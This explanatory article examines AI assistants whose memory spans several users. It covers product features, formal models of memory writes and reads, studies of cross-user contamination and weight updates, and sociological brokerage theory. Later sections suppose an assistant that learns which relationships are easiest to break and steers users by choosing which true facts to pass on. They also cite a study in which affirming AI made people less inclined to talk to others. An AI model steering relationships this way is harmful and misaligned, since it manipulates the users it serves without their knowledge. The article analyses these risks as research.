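# AI systems that remember across users, and their influence on relationships between those users

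## What it means for an AI system to remember across users

When OpenAI released its AI assistant ChatGPT in 2022, it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. It now keeps notes on its users, as its main competitors do, and several companies offer assistants that a whole team uses at once. Some of these use what they learn from one person when helping another. If the two people know each other, the assistant can end up with information from both about their relationship, and what it passes on, withholds or suggests can change how they get along.

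### How an assistant remembers at all

The assistant uses a language model, which produces a reply piece by piece by calculating what is likely to follow the text it has received. That calculation depends only on the model's weights (θ), the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and the context (x), all the text that the software gives the model for that reply. The reply y is drawn from a probability distribution p_θ(y | x), so anything from the past that affects it has to act through θ or x.

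The simplest kind of memory is the conversation so far. The software resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the model "remembers" the start of a chat only by rereading it. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a new chat begins without the old one.

To carry information from one conversation to the next, developers add a store outside the model, such as a database or a folder of files. The software saves notes there, such as "prefers short answers" or "works on the March launch". In later chats, it searches the store and copies the notes that look relevant into the model's context. The model itself does not change.

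In training, the developer uses records of conversations to adjust the model's numerical weights, making some replies more likely and others less. What the model learns is spread across those weights and affects its behaviour, so there is no separate note that anyone could look up or delete. Continual learning means updating a deployed model's weights from its ongoing use. Because all users talk to a model with the same weights, what it learns from some of them changes how it behaves toward all of them.

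### One person's memory, and memory across several people

A memory is user-bound if the system reads it only when serving the user it came from. Familiar examples are the personal memories of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which each assistant writes from the user's conversations. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software goes through a user's past chats in the background and writes up what it finds. The user can read a summary, correct it and choose which topics ChatGPT should bring up. The software also updates old entries, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into one about a past trip. *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Claude adds topics to its memory during a chat and uses the same memory in Cowork, where it carries out tasks.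 Users on the Free, Pro and Max plans can open, edit or delete each entry, and by default Claude saves nothing about topics such as health, religion or politics.

A memory like this can still contain a lot about other people. If someone complains to ChatGPT about a colleague every week, its memory will accumulate information about that colleague. But that information reflects only one person's view, and the colleague's own ChatGPT never uses it.

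Cross-user memory is any stored or learned information that comes from one user and can affect how the system treats another. For example, three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are preparing a product launch with one shared assistant, and Ana keeps the schedule. In a separate chat, Ben tells the assistant that he expects the schedule to slip and would rather work under Chloe. Ana later asks the assistant how to approach a talk with Ben. If its memory is user-bound, it can draw only on what Ana has told it. If it writes to and reads from a shared store, a memory that serves several users, Ben's remark may be in the context when it answers her. Even without repeating the remark, the assistant could suggest that Ana bring Chloe to the talk because of it.

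How much is at stake depends a good deal on who shares the memory and whether they know it.

### A group that knowingly shares one assistant

Sometimes a group openly shares an assistant. OpenAI announced shared projects for business customers in *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025) and later opened them to all users, including those with free accounts. Geekflare's *You can now share ChatGPT projects with your team* explains that ChatGPT can use a project's chats, uploaded files and custom instructions, and one member can pick up where another stopped. All members add to this memory and get answers that draw on it.

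In September 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Space (Holt, 2026, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*). People and AI edit the same documents there, which can hold text, charts, files and comments (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*). OpenAI first offered Space on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and by 20 November was extending it to the cheaper Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*).

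Shared documents are written and read by the people who share them and the AI they work with. It is harder to say who writes and reads the context kept by the "dots" that OpenAI launched alongside Space. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes dots as persistent agents, programs that retain context and keep working over time, and Space as a place to work with them. Keverenge also lists "shared team context" among the new features. It is unclear from that phrase whether a dot that has worked with Ben alone brings anything from that work into a document he shares with Ana.

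People who know that an assistant has heard everyone have some protection, because they can watch their words as they would in a meeting. That protection is weaker when the assistant takes part in both private and group chats. xAI sells Grok Bots, which are persistent assistants that each have a name and a job. A personal Bot's memory belongs to its owner, but according to xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, the Bot can use what its owner told it in private when it writes in a group chat, where everyone can read its messages. An owner who wants something kept out has to tell the Bot. The Bot also selects what to save without the owner's prior approval, and not every save appears in the chat. If Ben owned the Bot, he would have to foresee which of his remarks might come up in front of Ana without a full view of what the Bot had saved.

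### Pooled memory behind private chats

An organisation can also give each person a separate chat with the same assistant, which uses one shared memory in all the chats. Ana, Ben and Chloe each see only their own messages, not what the others have added to the shared memory. Because each chat looks private, people are likely to talk as they do in private.

Grok Team Bots fit this description. Each has a shared memory for the team and a separate memory for each member. According to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, a member can share a Bot with the whole team or with chosen people, and each member's chat stays private, even from the Bot's owner and Managers. The Bot can still learn things for the whole team, but the owner or a Manager approves what it learns from teammates, and it saves nothing personal about a member for the team. xAI promises that what the Bot remembers about working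 with one member stays between that member and the Bot.

This is the clearest account any of these companies gives, though it describes how the product should behave and reports no test of whether it does. The distinction it relies on, between facts about the team's work and facts about a person, is also hard to draw. A Manager might gladly approve "Ben's estimates usually run two weeks late" as a fact about the team's work, although it is also a fact about Ben.

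In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, part of an open-source project, which developers can use to give a team's AI agents a shared memory. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) lists four kinds of content: chat memory, procedures drawn from completed work, linked pages made from documents, and an index of the team's code. Chat memory matters most for relationships between users. The software distils conversations in four layers, the last of which is a "persona", a stable picture of who a user is and how they work. On Tencent's own benchmark, adding the persona raised an agent's accuracy in applying what it knew about a user from 48% to 76%.

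Each item in Team Memory has one of four visibility settings. "Private" lets only the owner read it, and "team" opens it to every member. "Restricted" opens it to particular users, roles or agents, and "agent" gives it to one agent. New items start as private, so the picture of Ben stays private to him until somebody deliberately shares it. Kerner found no process in the documentation for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already read and reused, or for resolving a conflict between two agents' memories.

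OpenAI has published less about the memory of its workspace agents, which it announced in April 2026 and made generally available on 22 May (*ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*). One employee builds an agent, for instance to sort customer feedback, and colleagues then use it in ChatGPT or in the messaging service Slack. OpenAI writes in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) that the agents "get better as teams use them" because they have memory and users can correct them in conversation. That implies that colleagues write to the memory by talking to the agent. Administrators can inspect every agent's configuration, updates and runs, but OpenAI does not state in the announcement who can read the memory, or whether something one colleague tells the agent in their own chat can surface in another's.

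### Strangers linked by one model

Two people with no project or employer in common may still use the same model. If the developer trains on their conversations, each slightly influences how the model later responds to the other. OpenAI can train on chats from ChatGPT's personal plans unless the user turns off the setting "Improve the model for everyone" (Carter, 2026, *Is ChatGPT Safe?*). For Grok Bot, xAI rules out training on a customer's data when the customer has Privacy Mode on. Anyone who leaves training on may contribute to this kind of memory, and everyone who uses the resulting model draws on it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products.

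Training is unlikely to pass Ben's remark about the schedule to Ana as a fact about Ben. A model more easily picks up a general way of responding. If it has learned from many conversations how to answer people who are annoyed with a colleague, it will answer both Ana and Ben that way when they are annoyed with each other. A slight tendency to encourage patience or grievance would then affect both people in a very large number of relationships, without revealing anyone's secrets. It is hard to judge from outside how far this happens, because knowing that OpenAI may train on chats doesn't tell us which ones it uses, how soon, or what the model learns from them.

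### Ties, principals and leverage

A tie is a relationship between two users, with a strength that can grow or shrink. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible ties, so Ana, Ben and Chloe have three and a department of twenty has 190. A shared store may hold something about each of those 190 ties from both people involved, whereas twenty user-bound memories keep each person's information separate.

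A principal is a person whose instructions and interests the assistant is meant to serve. A personal assistant has one, while a shared assistant has several, who may want different things. xAI faced a version of this problem when it set rules for Bots that pass work to other Bots. A Bot may do so only while it acts for one particular person. According to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, a personal Bot acts for its owner in the app but for nobody in a shared Slack thread, so it cannot pass work on there. A Team Bot in such a thread acts for whichever teammate mentioned it. These rules are a sensible way to decide who gives the instructions, but they don't settle whose interests the Bot should serve. When Ana asks a Team Bot how to handle Ben, she is giving the instructions, but Ben is also a principal, and an hour later he may ask the same Bot how to handle her.

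Leverage over a relationship is the ability to change a tie between two users by acting on one or both of them. One way to make this exact is to let w be the strength of the tie between Ana and Ben some weeks from now, and a any course of action open to the assistant, such as a way of answering the two of them over that time. The leverage is then the gap between the best and the worst it could bring about for the tie:

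L = max_a E[w | a] − min_a E[w | a]

where E[w | a] is the strength to expect if the assistant takes course a. The gap can be large even if the assistant never makes use of it, and it counts mending a tie as much as damaging one.

An assistant that knows only Ana has some influence over her relationship with Ben, because it can advise her to confront him or to drop the matter. But it knows Ben only through Ana, who may be wrong about him, and it can affect him only through her. An assistant that serves both may know that Ben doubts the schedule and that Ana has decided to extend it, though neither has told the other. It can prepare Ben for the talk Ana is planning, then see from his chat how the talk went. If the system learns from such outcomes, it can find out which kinds of advice move people closer together or further apart.

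It is also harder for Ana to check the adviser's view of Ben. Normally she can ask Ben, but this works less well if he has discussed his answer with the same adviser.

A mutual friend or a couples' counsellor also hears both sides of a quarrel, but both parties usually know this and can take it into account. When an assistant pools memory from private chats, Ana may not know that it has talked with Ben at all.

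### Capability, incentive and observed behaviour

An assistant's ability to change the relationship between Ana and Ben depends on what it can read and whom it talks to. The product rules above are relevant almost only to this ability. Its incentive to change the relationship depends on what its training rewards and what its provider earns when people turn to the assistant instead of to each other. Whether any assistant has strengthened or weakened relationships between its users is a question about observed behaviour, which only experiments or records of use can answer.

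A Grok Bot can use private remarks in a group chat, but that is not evidence that training favours using them to steer a friendship, or that any Bot has done so. A lack of known cases would also be weak evidence that nothing happens, because somebody would have to compare Ana's and Ben's chats to notice that the assistant had told them different things, and even the owner of a Grok Team Bot cannot open those chats.

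## How one user's words come to affect another user

Ben told the shared assistant that he expects the launch schedule to slip. Whether this affects Ana depends on what the software saves after his chat, what it looks up during hers, and what the model does with the result. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each step.

### Writing, reading and responding

Let S_t be the contents of the shared memory at step t. Ben, the user u_t, sends a message x_t. The assistant replies with y_t and may also take actions a_t, such as posting in a channel or querying a database. The software then updates the memory:

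S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)

The write operation W might add the whole exchange, a one-line summary ("Ben expects the schedule to slip") or nothing at all. At a later step t′, Ana asks how to approach her talk with Ben. The software selects whatever in the memory looks relevant to her request:

z_{t′} = R(S_{t′}, u_{t′}, x_{t′})

R is the read operation, and z_{t′} is the text that it adds to the model's context next to Ana's message. The model then produces a reply and any actions:

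(y_{t′}, a_{t′}) = f(u_{t′}, x_{t′}, z_{t′})

Ben's message can affect Ana's answer only through z_{t′}, since the message itself does not appear in this last formula. This gives the developer several chances to stop it. W can keep the remark out of the memory, or R can keep it out of the selection, as it does in a user-bound memory. If neither does, the model can still disregard the remark, but this is the weakest protection because it depends on the model's judgement every time.

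The formulas also suggest a test. To find out whether Ben's chat changed Ana's answer, an experimenter can run her request twice, once with the memory S as it stood before his chat and once with the memory that includes it:

S⁺ = W(S, u_Ben, x_Ben, y_Ben, a_Ben)

Nothing else differs, so apart from random variation in the model's output, any change in the answer comes from Ben's chat. The change may well be an improvement. If Ben had mentioned that the launch venue had moved, Ana would want her answer to reflect that. Yang and colleagues therefore use the term "cross-user contamination" only when the saved material was valid only for the first user and makes the second user's result worse.

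### A shared store

A shared store passes information from one user to another as written entries. An entry can be as specific as a quotation with a name attached, and it can reach the next user as soon as the software saves it. It is also fairly easy to trace and delete if the software records which user it came from.

GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, runs such a store for its coding assistant, Copilot. Copilot saves facts about a project, such as how to build the program, and makes them available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory on that project. It applies a user's personal preferences only to that user. When Copilot asks permission to save an entry, it now shows whether the entry will be visible to all contributors or only to the user, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

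Each project fact comes with a citation to the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current code before using the fact. Project owners can delete facts, and the software deletes any fact unused for 28 days. To test the checks, GitHub (2026) planted false facts whose citations led to irrelevant or nonexistent code. In every test case, the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory.

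An assistant can verify an entry about code by checking the code. But only Ben can confirm an entry such as "Ben would rather work under Chloe", and the assistant can hardly ask him on Ana's behalf without revealing that she is interested. Deleting the entry also would not correct any advice Ana had already received because of it.

An ordinary search can show one user's private entries to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosures to a search over a pooled store that returned other people's entries. Giving each user a separate partition, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the returned text could block these disclosures. None of these changes to retrieval addresses entries that someone has deliberately shared.

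According to the same survey, agents also repeat or assume things from a user's profile, and the user's replies then reinforce the profile. If the assistant asks Ana whether things are still tense with Ben, her answer gives it something new to save about the two of them, even if they were getting along fine.

### A shared conversation

In a group chat, the assistant works from the transcript, so from the next turn onward it has each user's exact words when it replies to anyone else. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Copilot, Agentforce, Continua and ElizaOS as assistants that can join group chats on services including Slack, Discord and WhatsApp.

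Tracing a request to the user who made it is easy as long as the transcript exists, because each message has an author and a time. Removing the request takes more care. If Ben asks for costs without decimals and the assistant agrees, the transcript also contains that agreement and every later answer that follows the rule. If the software has condensed older messages into a summary, the request may remain there after Ben deletes the original.

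Ana can also see Ben's request, but she would probably take it as a preference for his own report. The model must infer from the wording whether a request applies to one person, to one task or to everybody from now on, and it can get this wrong even when everyone means well. Users can also misuse shared memory against each other, as Patlan and colleagues showed with two working assistants.

### Contamination from harmless requests

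Yang and colleagues measured how often one user's harmless request spoils another's result in two systems. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It saves each question in a shared store, along with some background knowledge and the code that answered it, and reuses similar entries as examples. The researchers tested it on two public collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, could read the full history of its conversations with all users.

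The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each of which made sense for the user who introduced it but would cause an error for someone else. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent had solved correctly without it. They ran every pair three times and compared the outcomes with and without the earlier interaction in memory.

In semantic contamination, the agent applies one user's meaning of a term to other users' requests. A hospital user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. The next user asked the same question without that condition, but the agent's list still included cultures. In the Slack workspace, one user agreed with the assistant that the #general channel was for official announcements. Another user asked the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That channel was #general,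 but the assistant posted in #random and reached half as many people.

Transformation contamination affects how the agent processes a result. One user wanted a number of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asked about a different patient and got "nonzero" instead of 1. Procedural contamination affects how the agent carries out a task. One Slack user approved of skipping messages with links when counting activity. The agent then skipped them again when another user wanted a ranking by total messages.

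With unedited memory, the earlier interaction changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. Yang and colleagues then added a sanitiser that uses a language model to rewrite each interaction before the software saves it. The model keeps the core task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and removes local definitions, formatting rules and personal ways of working. If it cannot safely separate the two kinds of content, the software saves nothing. The table gives the contamination rates before and after this change.

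| Type of contamination | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → near zero |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → near zero |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → near zero |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The sanitiser did so well on Slack because the memory there consisted only of messages, so removing the sentence about links left the agent with no instruction to follow. EHRAgent also saves code, which can still contain a convention after the sanitiser has removed it from the text. For example, one user wanted to know only the size of a change in a patient's respiration. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. The sanitiser deleted the user's wish from the saved question, but the agent reused the code for the next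 user and answered 26, the range across all readings.

How much survived also depended on how closely the agent copied old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries have to join at least three. Such queries were harder for the agent to write from scratch, so it relied on saved examples more than it did with eICU, which has a simpler structure. Rounding rules and similar details therefore mostly disappeared from the eICU results but often survived in MIMIC-III. Procedural conventions were hard to remove from either because they shape the whole program and can't be removed by deleting a single line.

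Nearly all the failures on eICU were wrong answers that looked like ordinary answers. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures, which the user would at least notice.

These rates measure how often a misplaced convention changes the outcome when the agent is very likely to come across it, not how often contamination happens in an ordinary office. The researchers chose later tasks that resembled the earlier ones, and EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, of which it retrieved four. Some of the harm was slight. On Slack, an unwanted "Action item:" line at the end of a summary counted as contamination. Every run used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a stronger model might more often notice that a convention belonged to one person.

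None of the tasks involved a relationship, but the same mistake could easily affect one. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to leave Ben's estimates out of her summaries because she gets them from him directly. If it leaves them out of Chloe's summaries too, Chloe may conclude that Ben hasn't done any, even though nobody has revealed a secret or complained about him.

### Procedures distilled from many users

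A developer can also have the software save general advice instead of what each person said. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, ShareMem, in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Users' agents share experience, but each user's preferences stay tied to that user. A shared entry might include steps for booking a table on a certain website and a reminder to look up the user's dietary needs first, but it should not include anyone's actual dietary needs.

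ShareMem builds these entries in two stages. After a task, a language model compares the task record with up to five similar entries in that user's own collection, then adds, replaces or removes entries. It is instructed to replace personal details with general placeholders. Only the changes it accepts reach the second stage, where the model compares them with the shared pool and separately determines how to update the pool. When another user's agent starts a task, the software retrieves a total of up to five entries from that user's collection and the shared pool. The agent can also look up preferences during the task, but only those of the user it is serving.

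Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four language models, comparing it with a version that used only the user's own experience and preferences. On Mind2Web, where agents work through tasks on recorded web pages, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents arrange deliveries and travel to suit a particular person, it raised average task success by 1.3 to 2.5 points. It also raised scores on MemoryCode, which tests whether an agent follows a user's coding rules, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

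These gains are modest and depend on what the user's own history lacks. With one of the models, sharing added 4.1 points when a user had no experience with the website, but it added nothing when users had experience with the relevant website for nearly every task. Sharing also spreads bad experience. When the researchers replaced correct demonstrations with agents' own attempts, some of them failures, ShareMem lost 5.9 points and most of its advantage.

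The most relevant comparison is with Share-all, a version that also gives agents access to other users' preferences. It had lower average scores than ShareMem with all four models on both benchmarks that involve preferences. Share-all labels each preference with its owner and warns the agent against applying other people's preferences to the current user. Among the failed tasks in which the agent had seen such preferences, it had wrongly applied one in about 3.5% on VitaBench and 3.4% on MemoryCode, where the figure for Google's Gemma 4 was 10.7%. So the confusion that Yang and colleagues found with GPT-4o also occurs in newer models, even with labels, though the two sets of rates measure different things.

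Much of the benefit of shared memory therefore doesn't require sharing personal information between users. The evidence comes from tasks like booking and coding, where one person's preferences rarely matter to another. The conclusion may not hold when Ana asks about Ben. His private opinion of the schedule could then be the most useful thing in the shared memory, and a rule that keeps it from her would make the assistant's advice worse.

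Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, a paper from Amazon's cloud division, sort memories more finely. Their system, MIXUA, gives each entry one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with all agents, all users of one agent, or everyone. For each entry e they require that

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

Aud(e) is the set of user–agent pairs that may read entry e. G(e) is the set of pairs for which the entry is valid, and D(e) is the set of pairs it can reach without exposing something private about the user it came from. Contamination happens when the entry reaches a pair outside G(e), and a privacy breach happens when it reaches a pair outside D(e). For example, Ben's remark about the schedule may be valid for Ana but still expose something private about Ben.

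To enforce the boundary, MIXUA splits each task's record into a reusable part and a protected part and passes each to a separate writer. The writer that sees protected material can write only to its owner's memory, so it cannot mistakenly store a secret as general advice. This protection still depends on the split being correct. An optional later review of the whole store moves entries that have the wrong audience and merges duplicates.

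In the main test, five synthetic users worked with seven agents over three rounds. The researchers planted private facts in files near the tasks and stated each user's document preferences only in the first round. In the later rounds, MIXUA raised the pass rate by 13 to 16 points compared with no memory, depending on the version. A single memory shared by everyone raised it by 11.5 points, and a separate memory for each user–agent pair raised it by 4.3. MIXUA also retained 80% to 90% of the preferences.

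At most 0.02% of the privacy checks found a planted fact where another user could read it. Preferences spread more often: 0.9% to 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in another's memory. When Wang and colleagues also gave agents the wrong user's memories, the agents passed about as many tasks but followed only about a quarter of the current user's preferences. Task knowledge helped whoever received it, which fits what Hu and colleagues found.

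However, MIXUA does not account for relationships between its users. Each private fact belongs to exactly one user, and information can be available to one user or to all of them, but not to a group. Wang and colleagues point out that their rule therefore cannot handle a secret shared within a team. A remark by Ben about Ana does not fit the rule well either, since he made it but it concerns them both.

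These systems mostly pass general advice from one user to another, and they can do so quickly. In the VitaBench test, a new shared entry was available for other users' next tasks once the software had saved it. General advice can still convey an opinion of a particular person. "Add two weeks to engineering estimates" names no one, but on a team with one engineer, everybody knows whose estimates are meant.

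Such advice is also harder to trace than a person's own words. In one MemoryCode test, ShareMem reduced the experience of twenty users to a single shared entry, while a version that only added entries produced 493. If one of the twenty wanted to withdraw, the software would have to rebuild the entry without that person's records, which it could do only if it had kept track of them. MIXUA records which tasks, users and agents an entry came from, but Wang and colleagues did not evaluate inspection or deletion.

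### Updates to the model's weights

With continual learning, the shared memory is the model's weights θ, so there is no read step where Ben's contributions could be withheld from Ana.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates its models this way within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, described the method in September 2025 for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts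 the weights, tests the result and can release a new version about every five hours.

Other developers take longer or work on a smaller scale. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta released eight versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Meta trained them partly on users' conversations with the characters. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a public simulation of a computer desktop whose developers collected 746 recordings of real use over 14 days and continuously uploaded new versions as they trained on the recordings.

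A simplified formula for learning from rewards shows why this kind of training picks up what many users have in common:

θ_new = θ + η · (1/N) · Σ_i r_i ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here N is the number of interactions in the update, r_i is the reward for reply y_i, and x_i is the context, including the user's message. The gradient ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the direction of weight change that makes that reply more likely, and η sets the size of the step. Ben's chat contributes one of the N terms. If thousands of people react well to the same kind of reply, their terms point in a similar direction and add up. Anything specific to Ben's chat tends to have little effect among the other terms. Even the shared signal is weak, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to make progress.

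The formula also makes the assistant's replies more or less likely, whereas Ben's own message is only part of the context. A reward carries roughly one bit of information per episode, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to software for training language models. That is about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. A model trained to predict text can learn from every token, meaning a word or part of one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives the maximum as log V bits per token, where V is the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary. For V = 100,000 that is about 17 bits, so a remark of twenty tokens about Ben could supply over 300.

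A fact about Ben is therefore more likely to get into the weights if the developer trains the model to reproduce text that contains it. Meta does something close to this in part of its method. Its models generate several replies to each of a sample of real users' messages, a scoring model picks the best, and the chat model learns to reproduce it. If the chosen reply repeats something the user confided, the model may learn that too. Before training, Meta runs checks meant to remove anything that identifies a person. It also prunes near-duplicate messages and limits any one character to 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues say these last two steps are for variety, but reducing repetition also makes a model less likely to memorise a particular remark.

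Small groups are more worrying. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for single organisations. If a model learned only from the twenty people in Ben's department, N would be much smaller and he would come up in many of the conversations. Repeated complaints about his late estimates would then be a common pattern that the model could learn. Removing his name might not help, because his colleagues would recognise him from his job.

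Conventions can also spread through the model's weights. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that users often correct a reply in their next message. The correction may apply only to certain kinds of task, or it may not justify a lasting change at all. The paper's goal is a model that limits each change to the conditions where the feedback supports it. Otherwise, Ben's dislike of decimals could affect the replies that strangers receive.

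It is difficult to trace any of this to one person. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of a memory, but the same comparison here would require two trained models, one with Ben's chats and one without. Removing his influence is even harder. The company could go back to a version from before his chats, but it would lose everything the model had learned from other users since then. To be sure of removing only Ben's influence, it would have to start from that version and repeat all the later training without his chats. With an update every five hours, a chat from Monday morning could have contributed to more than thirty versions by the following Monday.

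## What an assistant that knows both sides can do to a relationship

Once the assistant can draw on Ben's remarks in Ana's chat, and on hers in his, it is a third party to their relationship. Sociologists have written about that position since at least 1908, when Georg Simmel argued in *Soziologie* that a pair changes as soon as a third person joins it. The third person can mediate between the two, profit from an existing quarrel, or start one to profit from it.

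The American sociologist Ronald Burt built a theory of networks around this position in *Structural Holes* (1992). A structural hole is a gap between people who could be useful to each other but are not in touch. A broker, who knows people on both sides, hears news from each and controls what either learns about the other. The advantage disappears if the two start talking. Burt measured how little room a broker i has with a quantity called constraint:

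C_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's contact that goes to person j, and the inner sum counts contact that reaches j through another person, q. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe talk only to the assistant, and it divides its contact equally among them. Each p_ij is 1/3, the inner sum is zero, and the constraint is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. If the three talk to each other as much as they talk to the assistant, the inner sum is 2/9 for each person and the constraint rises to 0.93. The assistant has the same memory in both cases, but it has much less room to influence anyone in the second.

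Burt had in mind people who pursue their own advantage. An assistant in the same position doesn't necessarily have that aim, and whether training could give it one is a separate question.

### Inferring who is close to whom

An assistant needs some estimate of how strong a relationship is before it can target it. If it serves only Ana, it can judge her relationship with Ben by how often she mentions him, what she asks him for and how she writes about him. With cross-user memory, it can also compare her account with his. Ana may describe Ben as the colleague she relies on most, while Ben asks in his own chats how to get off her project. Neither of them can make that comparison. The assistant could use it to clear up a misunderstanding, but it would also learn which relationships are easiest to break.

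Current systems are not very good at tracking who said what and who believes what. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on workplace conversations that a language model wrote for four industries. The conversations include disagreements and reversed decisions, and the right answer to a question can depend on who asks it. For example, "token" means a piece of text to a language specialist but a login credential to a system designer.

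The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. No system scored above 27.1% on questions about decisions that had changed. A plain keyword search of the messages scored 43.2% overall, higher than four of the five memory systems designed for AI agents. Those systems assume a single user, so they tend to replace an older statement with a newer one instead of keeping both as the views of two people. If Ana says the launch is on track and Ben says it isn't, the memory may no longer show that they disagree.

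These scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers kept a question only if a simpler search system had failed to answer it. They also used GPT-4o mini to build the memories and GPT-5 to answer, and stronger models now exist. But a better answering model alone would not solve the problem, because the systems failed to find the relevant message for 41% to 79% of the questions. The model had the message and still answered wrongly for only 7% to 24%.

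*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark built from 80,299 messages in 50 real Chinese group chats in which a deployed assistant took part. Some tasks involve recalling a fact from the chat, while others involve giving help that depends on such facts, like a travel reminder for a group that has moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April.

The strongest memory system scored 0.621 out of 1 on recall, compared with 0.570 for the same model when it read the whole conversation. On the requests for help, the memory system scored only 0.247, compared with 0.431 for the model with the whole conversation. Even with the whole conversation, the model's score fell from 0.505 when a request depended on a single memory to 0.303 when memories conflicted.

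Neither benchmark includes questions about how close two members of a group are. But both suggest that an assistant could have a lot of information about Ana and Ben and still misjudge their relationship. That would make its influence harder to steer, and it could still do harm. For example, it might advise Ana to be careful about a complaint that Ben dropped weeks ago.

### Introducing people, or leaving them apart

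Suppose Ben asks for help with a difficult supplier, and Chloe told the assistant last year how she dealt with the same one. The assistant can suggest that he talk to her, or it can give him her solution directly. The direct answer is quicker, but if Ben talks to Chloe, he might also find out that she is good at this and willing to help again.

A single-user assistant can recommend people its user has already mentioned. To match Ben with a colleague whose experience he doesn't know about, an assistant needs information from or about that colleague. A company directory may provide job titles, but it won't list the problems people have solved in private chats. In a large organisation, where most people have never spoken to each other, such introductions could be among the most valuable things an assistant does.

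An assistant's failure to introduce people is much harder to notice, because they don't know about the colleague they could have met. Experiments with recommender systems have tested how suggested contacts affect a network. There is also some evidence that talking to an AI can replace talking to a person. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name somebody they would normally discuss it with. The participants then talked to either an AI that affirmed their views or a neutral one.

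Participants who had talked to the affirming AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The differences were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations), and the researchers measured expectations, not whether the conversation took place. Still, an ordinary chatbot that always has time for Ana can make her a little less likely to go to Chloe, even without cross-user memory.

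### Choosing what to pass on

If the assistant passes on both Ben's doubts about the schedule and Ana's decision to extend it, it may prevent a dispute. If it tells Ana only about Ben's doubts, she may feel that he has no faith in her planning. If it tells Ben only about Ana's decision, he may think better of her for having noticed the problem herself.

All of these messages are true, so checking the assistant's statements for errors would miss most of this kind of influence. An assistant can make 2ⁿ different selections from n facts, or 1,024 from ten. This influence requires cross-user memory, or at least a shared conversation, because a single-user assistant can leave things out of its answers to Ana but has no information from Ben to withhold.

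The best evidence that an intermediary can help by selecting what people hear comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups whose members disagree. Each member first writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several candidate statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those rankings in a simulated election to choose a winning statement. The members read and criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

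*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the share who chose the AI's statement as just over 56%. Groups were less divided after the AI mediation, but not after simply reading each other's opinions. If that carries over to an office, a good summary could help Ana and Ben more than seeing everything the other has said.

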